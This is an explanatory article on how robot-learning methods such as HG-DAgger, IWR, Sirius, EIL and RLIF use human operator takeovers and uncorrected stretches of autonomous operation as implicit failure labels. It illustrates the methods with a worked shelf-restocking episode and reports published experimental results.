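# Human interventions and disengagements as failure labels in robot fleet data

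## What is an intervention label, and why do robot fleets use one?

Many robots and self-driving vehicles have an operator, on site or remote, who supervises them and can take control at any moment. Taking control or stopping the machine is called an intervention, or takeover. An intervention label is a judgement about the machine's behaviour that engineers infer from when the operator intervenes. They mark the behaviour just before a takeover as bad and, in many methods, mark behaviour that didn't lead to one as acceptable. These labels are implicit because the operator states neither judgement. Engineers use them to train robot arms, mobile robots and driving systems. The practice grew out of a problem with robots that learn by copying people.

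### Learning by imitation, and how small errors grow

A policy is the learned program that maps what a robot senses to what it does next. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle in which a policy runs: sensors measure the robot's body and surroundings, a model selects an action, a controller turns the action into motor commands, and new observations begin the next round.

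Imitation learning is a common way to train a policy, and its simplest form is behavioural cloning. People demonstrate the task while the system records pairs of observations and actions, and supervised learning then trains the policy to give high probability to the demonstrated action for each observation. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* that most large robot policies now predict a short sequence of actions at a time, called an "action chunk".

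Cloning is weak because the policy learns only from situations that the demonstrator reached. A competent demonstrator rarely knocks a jar over, so the data contain little about jars on their sides. The result is compounding error, in which one small error puts the policy in a situation slightly outside the data, where another error is more likely, and so on.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard bound on how an imitation policy's errors compound. Suppose the policy errs with probability ε per step in the demonstrator's situations, over a task of T steps. It then makes about Tε errors, and in the worst case each error spoils all the remaining steps, of which there can be nearly T. The policy can therefore take on the order of T²ε more bad steps than the demonstrator. For a robot that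 makes 10 decisions per second for one minute, T is 600. If ε is 0.001, the policy is 99.9% accurate on the demonstrations, but the bound allows 360 bad steps out of 600.

Continuous motor commands can make compounding error worse. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the error in execution can exceed the error on the training data by a factor that grows exponentially with the task length T. Their result holds even in systems where disturbances die away on their own, provided that the policy is smooth and deterministic. In experiments, Lazzati and colleagues found that action chunking reduces compounding error, partly because each action is then based on a slightly older observation.

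### Asking an expert about every situation

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) as a remedy. Engineers train a policy on demonstrations, let it run, errors included, and ask an expert for the correct action in every situation the robot visited. They add the answers to the dataset, retrain on the full dataset, and repeat. After a few rounds, the data cover the situations that the robot's own mistakes produce.

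The bound on extra cost then grows with T instead of T². It is uTε plus a constant, where u is the most extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the expert acts from then on. If recovery takes at most 10 steps, the bound for the robot with 600 decisions is about 6, compared with 360 for cloning. This comparison somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage, because ε is now measured in the situations the robot itself reaches, and those can be harder to learn.

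Recent evidence suggests that the situations in which labels are collected matter, as well as the number of labels. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) reports results for retrieving objects from clutter with 26,373 labels from each of two sources. Success was 66.7% when the labels came from the teacher's own runs and 87.8% when they came from situations the learner had visited. Increasing the teacher-run labels to 111,555 raised success only to 78.8%.

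Labeling becomes difficult when the expert is a person and the robot is real. If the robot makes 10 decisions per second, the person must give 600 answers for each minute it runs, without steering it. *Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (2012) describes this problem for a small drone that flew itself among trees while a pilot moved a joystick to show what it should have done. The pilot could easily choose between left and right but found it hard to judge how sharp the turn should be, because the drone did not respond to the joystick. When the drone swerved, the pilot's reaction time also delayed the correction. The researchers drew a sliding line on the camera image to give the pilot some feedback.

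In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) had ten people each train a robot to separate one object from a cluster, once by demonstrating the task and once by correcting recorded runs afterward, as DAgger requires. After 60 trajectories, the policies trained on demonstrations succeeded 60% of the time and those trained on corrections succeeded 40% of the time. This was a small pilot study on a single task, but the participants' corrections were often inconsistent, which fits the drone pilot's difficulty.

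One version of DAgger switches control between the person and the policy at random, so some of the person's commands get through. But Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that people perceive the switching as lag in the controls and start to overcorrect. It is also a safety risk, because a half-trained policy is driving a real machine.

### Supervised deployment and its log

The alternative is to let the robot work and allow a person to take full control at any time. In the test car that Kelly and colleagues used, the driver took over by turning the steering wheel and gave control back by pressing a button. *Learning to Fold* (Larchenko, 2026) describes a rig for a garment-folding competition that has a three-pedal foot switch and a pair of arms for the operator to hold. These arms follow the robot's arms while the policy controls the robot, so the operator can grab them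 in mid-motion without a jolt. Some systems have only an emergency stop, which lets the operator end the run but not show what the robot should have done.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a log from a project with up to 96 two-armed robots. While operators were still correcting the policy, the system stored each successful run whole, at 30 frames per second, and marked each frame to show whether the policy or a person had produced the action. Such a log records observations, actions, times and who was in control, but someone has to infer whether the robot was failing or doing well at a given moment.

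In a hypothetical episode, a robot restocks a shop shelf for 60 seconds and makes 10 decisions per second. Between 20.0 and 20.5 seconds it grips a carton badly, and the carton begins to slip. The operator takes over at 24 seconds, straightens the carton, and hands control back at 30 seconds for the rest of the episode.

| Time | In control | Decisions | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20.0 s | Policy | 200 | Restocking goes normally |
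| 20.0 to 20.5 s | Policy | 5 | The robot makes its mistake |
| 20.5 to 24.0 s | Policy | 35 | The carton slips |
| 24.0 to 30.0 s | Operator | 60 | The operator corrects the problem |
| 30.0 to 60.0 s | Policy | 300 | The robot carries on without a takeover |

The episode has 540 robot steps and 60 human steps. The log does not include the last column of the table. It records changes of control at 24.0 and 30.0 seconds, but it does not distinguish the half-second at 20.0 from the seconds around it or record why the operator took over. The entry would be the same if the carton had been secure and the operator had just disliked the look of the grip.

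### Who decides when control changes hands

In the shelf episode, the operator decided when to step in, so the arrangement was human-gated. In a robot-gated arrangement, the robot's software decides when to call for a person. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for judging robot behaviour, uses the same division and notes that the person supplies the corrective actions in both cases.

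*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) formally defines human-gated and robot-gated interventions. The human-gated criterion is a yes-or-no function of the situation, the robot's action, and the action the human would have taken. The robot-gated function takes only the situation and the robot's action. A human-gated takeover can therefore reflect a disagreement between the person and the policy, while a robot-gated one reflects whatever proxy for trouble the engineers built in.

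One current proxy is an estimate of progress. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) uses a general-purpose model to estimate task progress on a scale from 0 to 1 from camera images and a written instruction. The software calls a person if the estimate falls sharply within a short window, as when the robot drops an object, or stays flat over a longer one, as when the gripper keeps missing. On four simulated tasks, the best settings reached a balanced accuracy of at least 0.96, which is the average of the share of failed runs that the software flagged and the share of successful runs that it left alone. That is good, but a period without interventions means only that the estimate stayed within its limits, and perhaps no person looked at the robot during that time.

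The division does not cover every system. *BlenDAgger* (2026) has no gate and blends the person's corrections with the policy's actions, so the two can share control at the same moment.

Disengagement is a wider term that covers any end of autonomous control, whether the human or the system initiated it. A robot-gated call for help is a system-initiated disengagement based at least on the software's own estimate of trouble. Many other system-initiated disengagements are unrelated to any judgement about the robot's behaviour. *Learning from Fleet Experience* reports 30 faults on 22 robots during one training run of 96 robots over about seven hours. Grouping faults with a shared cause gives one event every 22 minutes across the fleet. In one case, a computer ran out of memory and four robots stopped together. If a log recorded only that autonomy had ended, a training method could mark all four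 robots as having behaved badly in the seconds before, even though they might have been packing phones correctly. The log therefore needs to record who or what ended autonomous control.

### Why fleets want the signal

The usual way to tell a learning robot how well it is doing is a reward function, a rule that scores its behaviour moment by moment. The rule can use exact positions in a simulator, but often not on a real robot. Larchenko trained for both settings in a competition entry. In simulation, the organisers' software measured the distances between points on the garment, and Larchenko built detailed rewards from them. Those measurements weren't available on the physical robot, and Larchenko had about a week to work with it. Larchenko therefore used human takeovers as the signal, treating each one as a sign of a recent failure and counting robot frames far from any takeover as mostly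 fine. Larchenko calls this a crude replacement and expected a learned reward to do better.

Paying people to annotate recordings is another option. Wan and colleagues describe a procedure in which an annotator draws a curve of a recorded run's progress from 0 to 1. This gives every frame a score, but the annotator has to watch the whole recording. A cheaper annotation is a single mark of success or failure per run, which *Learning from Fleet Experience* uses once its operators stop correcting the policy. Unlike a takeover, which has a time attached, the single mark does not show when the failure happened, so the method approximates it with up to three seconds of video from just before the end of a failed run.

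Intervention labels also take no extra work to collect if somebody is already supervising the robot, and a small amount of intervention data can be enough to train a policy. In *Expert Intervention Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) trained a driving policy from scratch to avoid collisions with about one minute of expert control. The policy learned from the stretches when the expert left the car alone as well as from the corrections. Even emergency stops can be used for training. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) assume that the true reward is unknown and use the operator's choices to stop the robot or not to improve an existing policy that already captures something of the task. They treat each choice as a direct but partial signal, since it can rule out a behaviour without showing what should replace it, so their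 method also keeps the new policy close to the old one.

Intervention labels come at no extra cost only while the human supervision that produces them is itself worth paying for. Li and colleagues say they automated the gate because constant watching is a burden, and that burden grows with every robot added to a fleet.

### The two inferences

Apart from the corrections themselves, everything a training method gets from takeovers depends on two inferences. The first is that a takeover means the robot was behaving badly, and the second is that an uncorrected stretch of autonomous operation means its behaviour was acceptable.

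Spencer and colleagues model an operator for whom both are sound. The operator considers some set of situations and actions good enough, leaves the robot alone while it stays within that set, and takes over as soon as the robot leaves it. This operator has one fixed standard, never looks away, never takes over out of caution, and reacts instantly.

The operator in the shelf episode already differs a little, taking over at 24.0 seconds although the robot left the good-enough set at 20.0. If every decision before the takeover is labelled good enough because the operator did not intervene, that label covers all of the first 240 decisions, including the 5 in which the robot gripped the carton badly. A training method can avoid this only by extending the "bad" label backwards from the takeover, and the log does not record how far back to go.

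## How do methods that copy actions use takeovers and uncorrected stretches?

HG-DAgger, the human-gated form of DAgger that Kelly and colleagues tested on a car, avoids mislabelling the robot's steps by discarding them all and training only on what the operator did. Two later methods copy the robot's steps as well as the operator's, and one of them leaves out the steps just before each takeover. The three methods date from 2018 to 2022, and many newer ones build on them or use them as baselines.

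### Training on the corrections alone

HG-DAgger starts with a policy cloned from demonstrations. The policy runs until the operator judges that it has left the "permitted set", the situations that this operator regards as safe. The operator then takes over, steers back to safety and returns control. The software records training data only while the operator is in control. Engineers add these recordings to the demonstrations and retrain the policy in rounds, as in DAgger.

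In the shelf episode, HG-DAgger keeps the 60 operator steps from 24.0 to 30.0 seconds and drops all 540 robot steps. Nobody has to decide how far back the mistake goes, because the bad grip never enters the dataset. But the dataset also contains nothing to indicate that the grip was bad. The policy learns to straighten a slipping carton, but even if it copies that recovery perfectly, it can keep gripping cartons badly and needing to recover.

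Kelly and colleagues also used the takeovers to estimate risk. Their policy is an ensemble of neural networks that each propose steering and speed commands. The networks tend to disagree in situations that are rare in the training data. They measure this disagreement as "doubt", the square root of the sum of the squared variances of the proposed commands. The software logs the doubt at each takeover, and the risk threshold is the mean of the last quarter of the log. Earlier entries are less relevant to the final policy because they come from less-trained policies.

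To test the threshold, they started the finished policy in simulated situations on either side of it. The car had about 0.6 collisions and 0.6 road departures per kilometre from starts below the threshold, compared with 7.5 and 12.1 from starts above it. All the starts came from the same moderate range of positions, headings and speeds, so the gap isn't just due to extremely dangerous starting points, and the moments when people took over did carry information about risk.

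The driving task was to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. Each method began with the same policy, cloned from 10,000 labelled steps, and received about 2,000 more labelled steps in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or further cloning. DAgger became unstable in the late rounds, when the policy was in control more of the time. Kelly and colleagues suspect that perceived lag in the controls made the driver's labels less accurate.

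Kelly and colleagues then tested a real car with simulated obstacles. Over 5,000 samples, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and one road departure, and the cloned policy had one collision and six departures. HG-DAgger and DAgger differed by only two events, and Kelly and colleagues warn that the data are too limited for statistical significance.

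*Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a survey, criticizes HG-DAgger for teaching a robot to recover from errors but not to stay where it should be. This slightly overstates the problem, since the demonstrations in the dataset show ordinary operation. Still, after five rounds in the driving experiment, corrections made up nearly half of the data, which included none of the policy's own good driving.

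### Keeping the robot's own steps

In *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020) worried that a policy retrained without the robot's steps could change a lot between rounds and start making new mistakes in places where nobody has corrected it. Their method, intervention-weighted regression (IWR), therefore copies the robot's actions along with the human ones. The robot's steps keep the new policy close to the old one, so it still reaches the situations for which corrections exist.

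Copying all steps equally would leave the corrections with little influence, since they are only 60 of the 600 steps in the shelf episode. IWR therefore puts human and robot steps in separate datasets and draws equally many from each for every training batch. Training minimises the sum of two squared errors:

‖π(s_H) − a_H‖² + ‖π(s_R) − a_R‖²

Here π(s) is the action that the policy proposes in situation s, a is the recorded action, and H and R mark human and robot steps. Each group gets half of the total weight, so each of the 60 human steps gets 1/120 of the total and each of the 540 robot steps gets 1/1,080. A human step therefore counts nine times as much as a robot step.

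The weighting depends on an assumption about where people intervene. Manipulation tasks often have bottlenecks, such as pushing a pod into a coffee machine, where a small error makes the attempt fail. Mandlekar and colleagues reason that operators tend to take over when the robot has trouble entering a bottleneck and hand control back once it is through. If so, the human-controlled steps show where precision matters and how to achieve it.

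The tests of IWR used a simulated robot arm, starting from 30 demonstrations and adding three rounds of interventions. In the threading task, the arm had to pick up a rod and insert it into a ring. IWR reached 87.3% success, compared with 75.3% for HG-DAgger and 74.7% for a variant that copied all steps without balancing them. On a coffee-machine task with three operators, IWR reached 87.5% and HG-DAgger 69.6%. These figures use the best saved version of the policy from each training run, which inflates the results for every method.

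Each method had gathered its own data, so IWR might have won because its better intermediate policies produced better data. Mandlekar and colleagues checked this by swapping the datasets. IWR still reached 87.3% on the threading data gathered with HG-DAgger. Balancing added 7 to 10 percentage points on the other two methods' data, but only about 1 point on IWR's own. The results from these two simulated tasks therefore support copying robot steps fairly well, but give weaker support for the exact weighting.

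IWR handles the shelf episode badly because it copies the five steps of the bad grip and the 35 steps in which the carton slips, and weights them the same as the robot's good work. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) criticizes IWR for not suppressing the actions that probably led to the takeover.

### Leaving out the steps before a takeover

*Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) presents Sirius, which addresses this fault by sorting steps into four classes: demonstration, intervention, robot and pre-intervention. The pre-intervention class holds the robot's last 15 actions before each takeover. Liu and colleagues chose that length because their operator took about two seconds to react, and their robot performs roughly 15 actions in that time.

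Training uses weighted behavioural cloning. It looks for the policy π that maximises the average, over all recorded steps, of

w(c) · log π(a | s), where w(c) = P\*(c) / P(c)

The term π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to the recorded action a in situation s. P(c) is the share of the dataset in class c, and P\*(c) is the share that engineers want the class to have. A class that makes up 10% of the data and should count for 50% gets a weight of 5. Sirius sets the shares as follows:

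- Interventions get one half.
- Pre-intervention steps get zero.
- Demonstrations keep their actual share.
- Ordinary robot steps get whatever remains.

The third rule also departs from IWR, which pools demonstrations with robot steps. If the dataset holds the shelf episode and 200 demonstration steps, IWR lowers the weight of each demonstration step from 1, its weight in plain cloning, to about 0.54. Sirius keeps it at 1 and lowers the weight of each ordinary robot step to about 0.38. Liu and colleagues wanted to preserve the demonstrations' weight because early policies produce poor data.

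The table below shows how the three methods treat the shelf episode without the demonstrations. The weights average 1 over the 600 steps. The Sirius column uses the method's 15-action window, which lasts 1.5 seconds at this robot's rate of 10 actions per second.

| Part of the episode | Steps | HG-DAgger | IWR | Sirius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal restocking, 0 to 20.0 s | 200 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
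| Bad grip, 20.0 to 20.5 s | 5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Carton slips, 20.5 to 22.5 s | 20 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Carton slips, 22.5 to 24.0 s | 15 | 0 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Operator corrects, 24.0 to 30.0 s | 60 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Robot carries on, 30.0 to 60.0 s | 300 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

The takeover came too late for the window to cover the mistake. The window removes 15 steps of slipping, but the bad grip stays in the robot class and gains a little weight, because fewer robot steps now share the same half of the total weight. Even when the window covers a mistake, a weight of zero only stops the policy from copying the bad action, and the training objective does not lower that action's probability.

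Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on four single-arm tasks. The two simulated tasks were fitting a nut over a column, and assembling a hook and hanging a wrench on it. The two hardware tasks were mounting gears on shafts and packing a coffee pod. They report that after three rounds, Sirius's success rate was 8% higher in simulation and 27% higher on hardware than that of the best methods they compared it with, which included IWR.

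The larger gain, on hardware, is supported by less evidence than the gain in simulation. In simulation, the researchers trained each method three times, ran 100 trials of each saved version of the policy, and averaged the results of the best three versions. On hardware, they trained each method once, tested five saved versions in five trials each, then ran 32 trials of the most promising one. One operator supervised each task, so the results may also depend on that person's skill and tolerance for risk.

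In an ablation on first-round data from the simulated tasks, Liu and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to see what each contributed. Success fell when they treated the pre-intervention steps as ordinary robot steps, and also when they removed the special treatment of either interventions or demonstrations. Success peaked when interventions had half of the weight and fell with a larger or smaller share. The results support having a pre-intervention class, since leaving out the steps before a takeover helped on these tasks, but they don't show that 15 actions is the right length for another operator or robot.

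### Three readings of silence

The methods differ in how they use uncorrected stretches. HG-DAgger discards them, IWR copies them, and Sirius copies them except near takeovers. In the shelf episode, this difference affects at least 500 steps of good restocking, far more than the 40 steps around the mistake.

Another experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that much of this uncorrected data can be deleted without hurting performance. They capped the dataset at 500 runs, when the nut task had produced more than 3,000 and the tool task more than 1,600, and compared five rules for choosing which runs to delete. Deleting the runs with the fewest interventions first worked better than the other four rules, including deleting the most heavily corrected runs first. It also matched or beat keeping every run, and training converged twice as fast. The remaining runs had both more human steps and a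 wider range of situations, so the result doesn't show which of the two mattered.

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, argue that all three methods misuse uncorrected stretches. They take non-intervention to mean that the operator judged the robot good enough. HG-DAgger ignores that judgement, while IWR and Sirius overinterpret it by treating the robot's exact action as the right answer. *MILE* instead models the decision to intervene, so that a takeover becomes likely when the operator's own action seems better than the action expected from the robot by more than the effort of intervening. An uncorrected stretch then implies only that the difference was probably small.

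With a real arm and a human operator, Korkmaz and Bıyık's method reached 80% success at fitting a block through a hole after four rounds of three runs each, while HG-DAgger, IWR and Sirius struggled to improve. The comparison put the older methods at a disadvantage because it withheld the demonstrations they normally train on. In a simulated test, they became competitive once they were given some demonstrations. The simulated operators also intervened according to Korkmaz and Bıyık's own model, which presumably helped the method built on it.

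### Use in 2025 and 2026

Large systems still use HG-DAgger. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, it forms the stage between learning from demonstrations and learning from the robots' own runs, and it raised mean success over five tasks from 36.3% to 81.0%. The policy there produces actions in chunks of 30, so a chunk can span a change of control. The software trains only on chunks produced entirely by the operator, and it skips the first few after each takeover, when people may hesitate or move the controls abruptly. If the shelf robot used chunks of ten actions, only 51 of the 60 human steps could start an entirely human chunk, even before the software skipped any.

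It is also a common baseline, for example in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) and *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026). *Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation* (2026) instead uses a baseline that copies human and robot steps without weights, much like the unbalanced variant of IWR.

*DexHiL* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the Sirius formula to robot hands. It also gives interventions half of the weight, but it is less selective about the steps before a takeover. From each run with interventions, it keeps only the part from the start of the last intervention to the end of the task. In the shelf episode, that would remove the bad grip and all of the slipping, along with 200 good steps. After three rounds, success on two tasks was 20 and 30 percentage points higher than with a similar amount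 of ordinary demonstration data.

Other recent methods use the steps before a takeover as examples of what to avoid. *Human-assisted Robotic Policy Refinement via Action Preference Optimization* (2025) labels a fixed number of these steps undesirable, so engineers still have to guess the number. The Meituan Robotics Team's *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) lets the operator choose where the undesirable stretch begins. The operator pauses the robot near a failure, selects an earlier moment in the recording, moves the robot back to that position and demonstrates a better continuation. The software stores the replaced stretch as a negative example and the new one as a positive example. A policy trained on both kinds of example succeeded in 70% of 30 trials at plugging in an Ethernet cable and outperformed HG-DAgger trained on data gathered the same way.

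*Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) weights the robot's uncorrected steps partly by how the run ended. They get no weight if the run failed, and if it succeeded, each gets a learned weight based on an estimate of how much it helped. Demonstrations and interventions get full weight by default.

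## How do methods that learn a value or a reward use them?

Sirius can stop a policy from copying the steps before a takeover, but it doesn't teach the policy to avoid them. A method that learns to score actions can do this by giving bad actions low scores. The score usually comes from a value function, Q(s, a), which estimates how well things will go if the robot takes action a in situation s. The policy then favours the actions with the highest scores.

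Later work often uses three such methods as baselines: Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), reinforcement learning from intervention feedback (RLIF) and proxy value propagation (PVP). All three learn from takeovers, but they treat the periods between takeovers differently.

### Expert Intervention Learning

*Learning from Interventions* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) introduced EIL. The method assumes the idealised operator described earlier, who takes over the moment the robot's behaviour stops being good enough. With such an operator, every step in the log gives some information about the score.

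EIL sorts the steps into three datasets. The "good enough" set holds the robot's steps up to some point before a takeover, and all of its steps in a run without one. The "bad" set holds the robot's last steps before a takeover. Engineers can add the operator's first few steps to the "bad" set if the operator needs a moment to get the robot out of trouble. The "intervention" set holds all the operator's steps.

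In EIL the score is a cost, so the policy picks the action with the lowest Q. Each dataset puts a constraint on Q, where B is a fixed threshold:

| Dataset | Constraint | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Good enough | Q(s, a) ≤ B | max(0, Q(s, a) − B) |
| Bad | Q(s, a) > B | max(0, B − Q(s, a)) |
| Intervention | Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for every other action a′ | Sum over a′ of max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)) |

The last column gives the hinge losses, which are zero when Q satisfies the constraint and grow in proportion to the violation. They are easier to minimise than a count of broken constraints, which usually stays the same when Q changes slightly. Training minimises the first two losses plus λ times the third. Spencer and colleagues set λ to 1 and B to 0, since only the ranking of actions matters.

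The first constraint is weaker than a requirement to copy the robot's action. The robot's action in an uncorrected step has to score no worse than B, but another action may score better. EIL therefore doesn't treat the robot's exact action as the right answer, a fault that Korkmaz and Bıyık later found in IWR and Sirius.

The losses include no safety margin, so a score equal to B for every action gives a total loss of zero. A low loss therefore does not prove that the score separates good actions from bad ones.

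EIL also requires choosing how many steps before a takeover count as bad. Spencer and colleagues used the last 15, because their robot planned 15 steps ahead and had typically been planning its way into trouble for about that long. They considered this planning horizon more important than the expert's reaction time, which was usually much shorter. In the shelf episode, the 15-step window misses the bad grip, as Sirius's window does, so EIL trains the grip's score to be good enough.

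### What EIL guarantees, and what copying corrections doesn't

Engineers train EIL in rounds, like DAgger, and retrain on all the data after each round. The guarantee compares the resulting policies with the best single set of parameters that anyone could have chosen in hindsight. Let ε be the average loss of those parameters over N rounds. The regret, R, is the amount by which the average loss of the actual policies exceeds ε. At least one of the N policies then has an expected loss of at most

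ε + R

in the situations that this policy itself produces. The proof is short. By definition, the policies' average loss is ε + R, and the best of them can't be worse than the average.

Retraining on all the data makes R shrink roughly as 1/N if the loss is strongly convex in the parameters (roughly, bowl-shaped with a single lowest point). Neural networks don't meet this condition. The other term, ε, shrinks only if some score can fit the labels. If EIL labels some bad grips as good enough and similar ones as bad, more rounds won't remove the contradiction. Spencer and colleagues found in simulation that an inconsistent expert limits performance.

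The same argument applies to each term of the loss separately. EIL can learn from emergency stops alone if it uses only the first two terms. If it uses only the third, it becomes a version of HG-DAgger, and the guarantee covers only how well the policy copies recoveries.

Spencer and colleagues give a small example of why imitating the expert's corrections isn't enough. A robot can go left or right at a junction. Going right never leads to a takeover, while going left leads to a second junction where the expert always takes over and demonstrates another left turn. A policy that turns left at both junctions causes a takeover on every run. But this policy and one that goes right at the start both have zero loss on the corrections, so that loss can't be used to pick the better policy. The example leaves out the initial demonstrations that HG-DAgger normally trains on, which could show the robot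 which way to go at the first junction.

### The small-car test

Spencer and colleagues tested EIL on a one-tenth-scale car. At each step the car chose one of 64 short manoeuvres and carried out only its first command. Each manoeuvre's score was a weighted sum of a few features, such as distance to the nearest obstacle, distance from the intended path and sharpness of the turn. When the human expert drove, the software matched the expert's path to the most similar manoeuvre.

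The task was a sharp right turn. Every method began with the same very bad weights and one complete demonstration, then trained for 24 rounds of 70 steps. The table lists how many steps each method needed before the car consistently avoided collisions. Jerkiness measures how much the steering angle keeps changing.

| Method | Expert steps | Total steps | Jerkiness of the final policy |
|---|---|---|---|
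| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| Behavioural cloning | Not reached after 1,680 | Not reached after 1,680 | 0.0090 |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 |

HG-DAgger therefore learned to avoid collisions with less data of both kinds, but EIL's final policy was 38% less jerky. Spencer and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data. HG-DAgger learned almost entirely from recoveries, which are abrupt, while EIL also learned from the smooth driving when the expert did not intervene. This explanation is plausible, but the test involved only one expert and one turn, and the results table includes no measure of variation between runs.

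In simulation, EIL needed fewer expert steps and fewer total steps than the other methods. The simulated expert took over whenever the cost passed a fixed threshold, and that cost had the same mathematical form as the one EIL learned, so the method's assumptions held almost exactly.

### RLIF: a penalty for each takeover

EIL and HG-DAgger use the operator's corrections as examples to follow. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) argue that noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it well. Their example is a safety driver who brakes hard just before a crash. A policy that copies the driver learns to brake hard, when it should learn to avoid getting so close to a collision.

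Later evidence supports their concern about the quality of corrections. In one task in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), HG-DAgger's success rate fell to 40% as flawed corrections accumulated, while a method that balanced imitation with reinforcement learning reached a stable 100%. In a study with eight participants, *Q-OIL* (2026) estimates that the human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9% of corrections.

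RLIF gives the robot's last step before a takeover a reward of −1 and every other step a reward of 0. It then applies ordinary reinforcement learning, which looks for a policy that maximizes reward over time. The data also includes the operator's steps, but RLIF does not train the policy to copy them.

In reinforcement learning, the value of an action is the expected sum of the rewards that follow:

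Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The discount γ, which Luo and colleagues set to 0.99, makes later rewards count for less. In the shelf episode, the last step before the takeover gets the full penalty. The bad grip began 40 steps before the takeover, and 0.99⁴⁰ is about 0.67, so about two thirds of the penalty reaches it without anyone having to choose a window.

But in this one episode, the good step just before the bad grip gets 0.66 of the penalty, almost as much as the grip itself. Even a good step at 10 seconds gets 0.24. RLIF can find the mistake only by comparing episodes. If a takeover follows 80% of bad grips and 5% of good ones, always after 40 steps, the bad grip has a value of about −0.54 and the good grip about −0.03. RLIF needs enough episodes of both kinds to learn this difference.

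### What the bound for RLIF assumes

Luo and colleagues bound how far the learned policy can fall short of the best possible one. The bound depends on a model of when the operator takes over, in which the operator has one policy for acting and a possibly better one for judging. The operator takes over with probability β, which is above one half, when their own action would be better than the robot's by more than a tolerance δ, according to the judging policy's value function. Otherwise, they take over with probability 1 − β. Luo and colleagues also assume that neither of the operator's two policies would itself draw avoidable takeovers.

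If V\* is the value of the best policy under the task's true reward, the shortfall is at most

min(V\* − V_judge, V\* − V_act) + δε / (1 − γ)

Here ε is how often the learned policy's actions differ from the judging policy's or the acting policy's, whichever is more often. Because of the first term, the robot can benefit from an operator who judges well but acts badly. The second term grows with the operator's tolerance. For example, if true rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, values can reach 100. A tolerance of 0.1 and an ε of 0.5 then add 5 to the bound.

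The corresponding bound for DAgger has only V\* − V_act as its first term, so RLIF's bound is never larger. This compares worst cases and doesn't show that RLIF will do better on any particular task. The operator model is also simple, with mistaken and missed takeovers happening at the same fixed rate in every situation and no reaction delay.

### Experiments with RLIF

Luo and colleagues first used simulated operators on three tasks: turning a pen with a robot hand, moving a two-legged figure forward, and moving a one-legged figure forward. Each task had three operators, ranging from poor to good, and the table shows the average over the three operators. The pen scores are success rates in percent. For the other two tasks, a score of 100 matches a reference expert.

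| Task | RLIF, takeovers based on value | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pen | 77.8 | 35.1 | 54.0 |
| Two-legged figure | 103.8 | 67.1 | 36.8 |
| One-legged figure | 108.5 | 90.9 | 48.7 |

RLIF's advantage over HG-DAgger was largest with poor operators. On the two-legged task, with an operator who scored about 20, RLIF trained a policy that scored 102.9, while HG-DAgger's policy scored 11.9.

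This operator's corrections were poor, but the takeovers were very well timed because a value function trained on near-expert data triggered them. The HG-DAgger operators had no such value function and took over when the robot's action differed too much from their own. When Luo and colleagues replaced the value function with one trained on data from an operator at 10% of expert level, the RLIF score fell from 102.9 to 33.6. RLIF can therefore tolerate poor corrections much better than poorly timed takeovers.

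RLIF scored 90.9 on the one-legged task even when takeovers happened at random times, which carry no information about mistakes. At least some of its success in simulation must therefore come from something other than the timing of takeovers. The method began with 50 expert runs on that task, which may account for part of the score.

Luo and colleagues also tested RLIF on a real arm, with a human operator who took over by touching a 3D mouse. Starting from five imperfect demonstrations, the arm learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm, and it succeeded in all 20 test trials after six rounds, or about 20 minutes. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with 95% success after seven rounds. These runs lasted at most 50 steps, so any penalty kept at least 0.6 of its size when discounted back to the first step. A penalty at the end of a 600-step run would keep about 0.002.

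Several newer methods modify RLIF's reward. *Res-HIL* (2026) spreads the penalty over a fixed number of steps before the takeover, with the largest share on the last step, and also rewards success at the task. This brings back the window, but steps near its start count for less. Pronovost and colleagues treat RLIF as the version of their method that doesn't push the learned policy towards an existing one.

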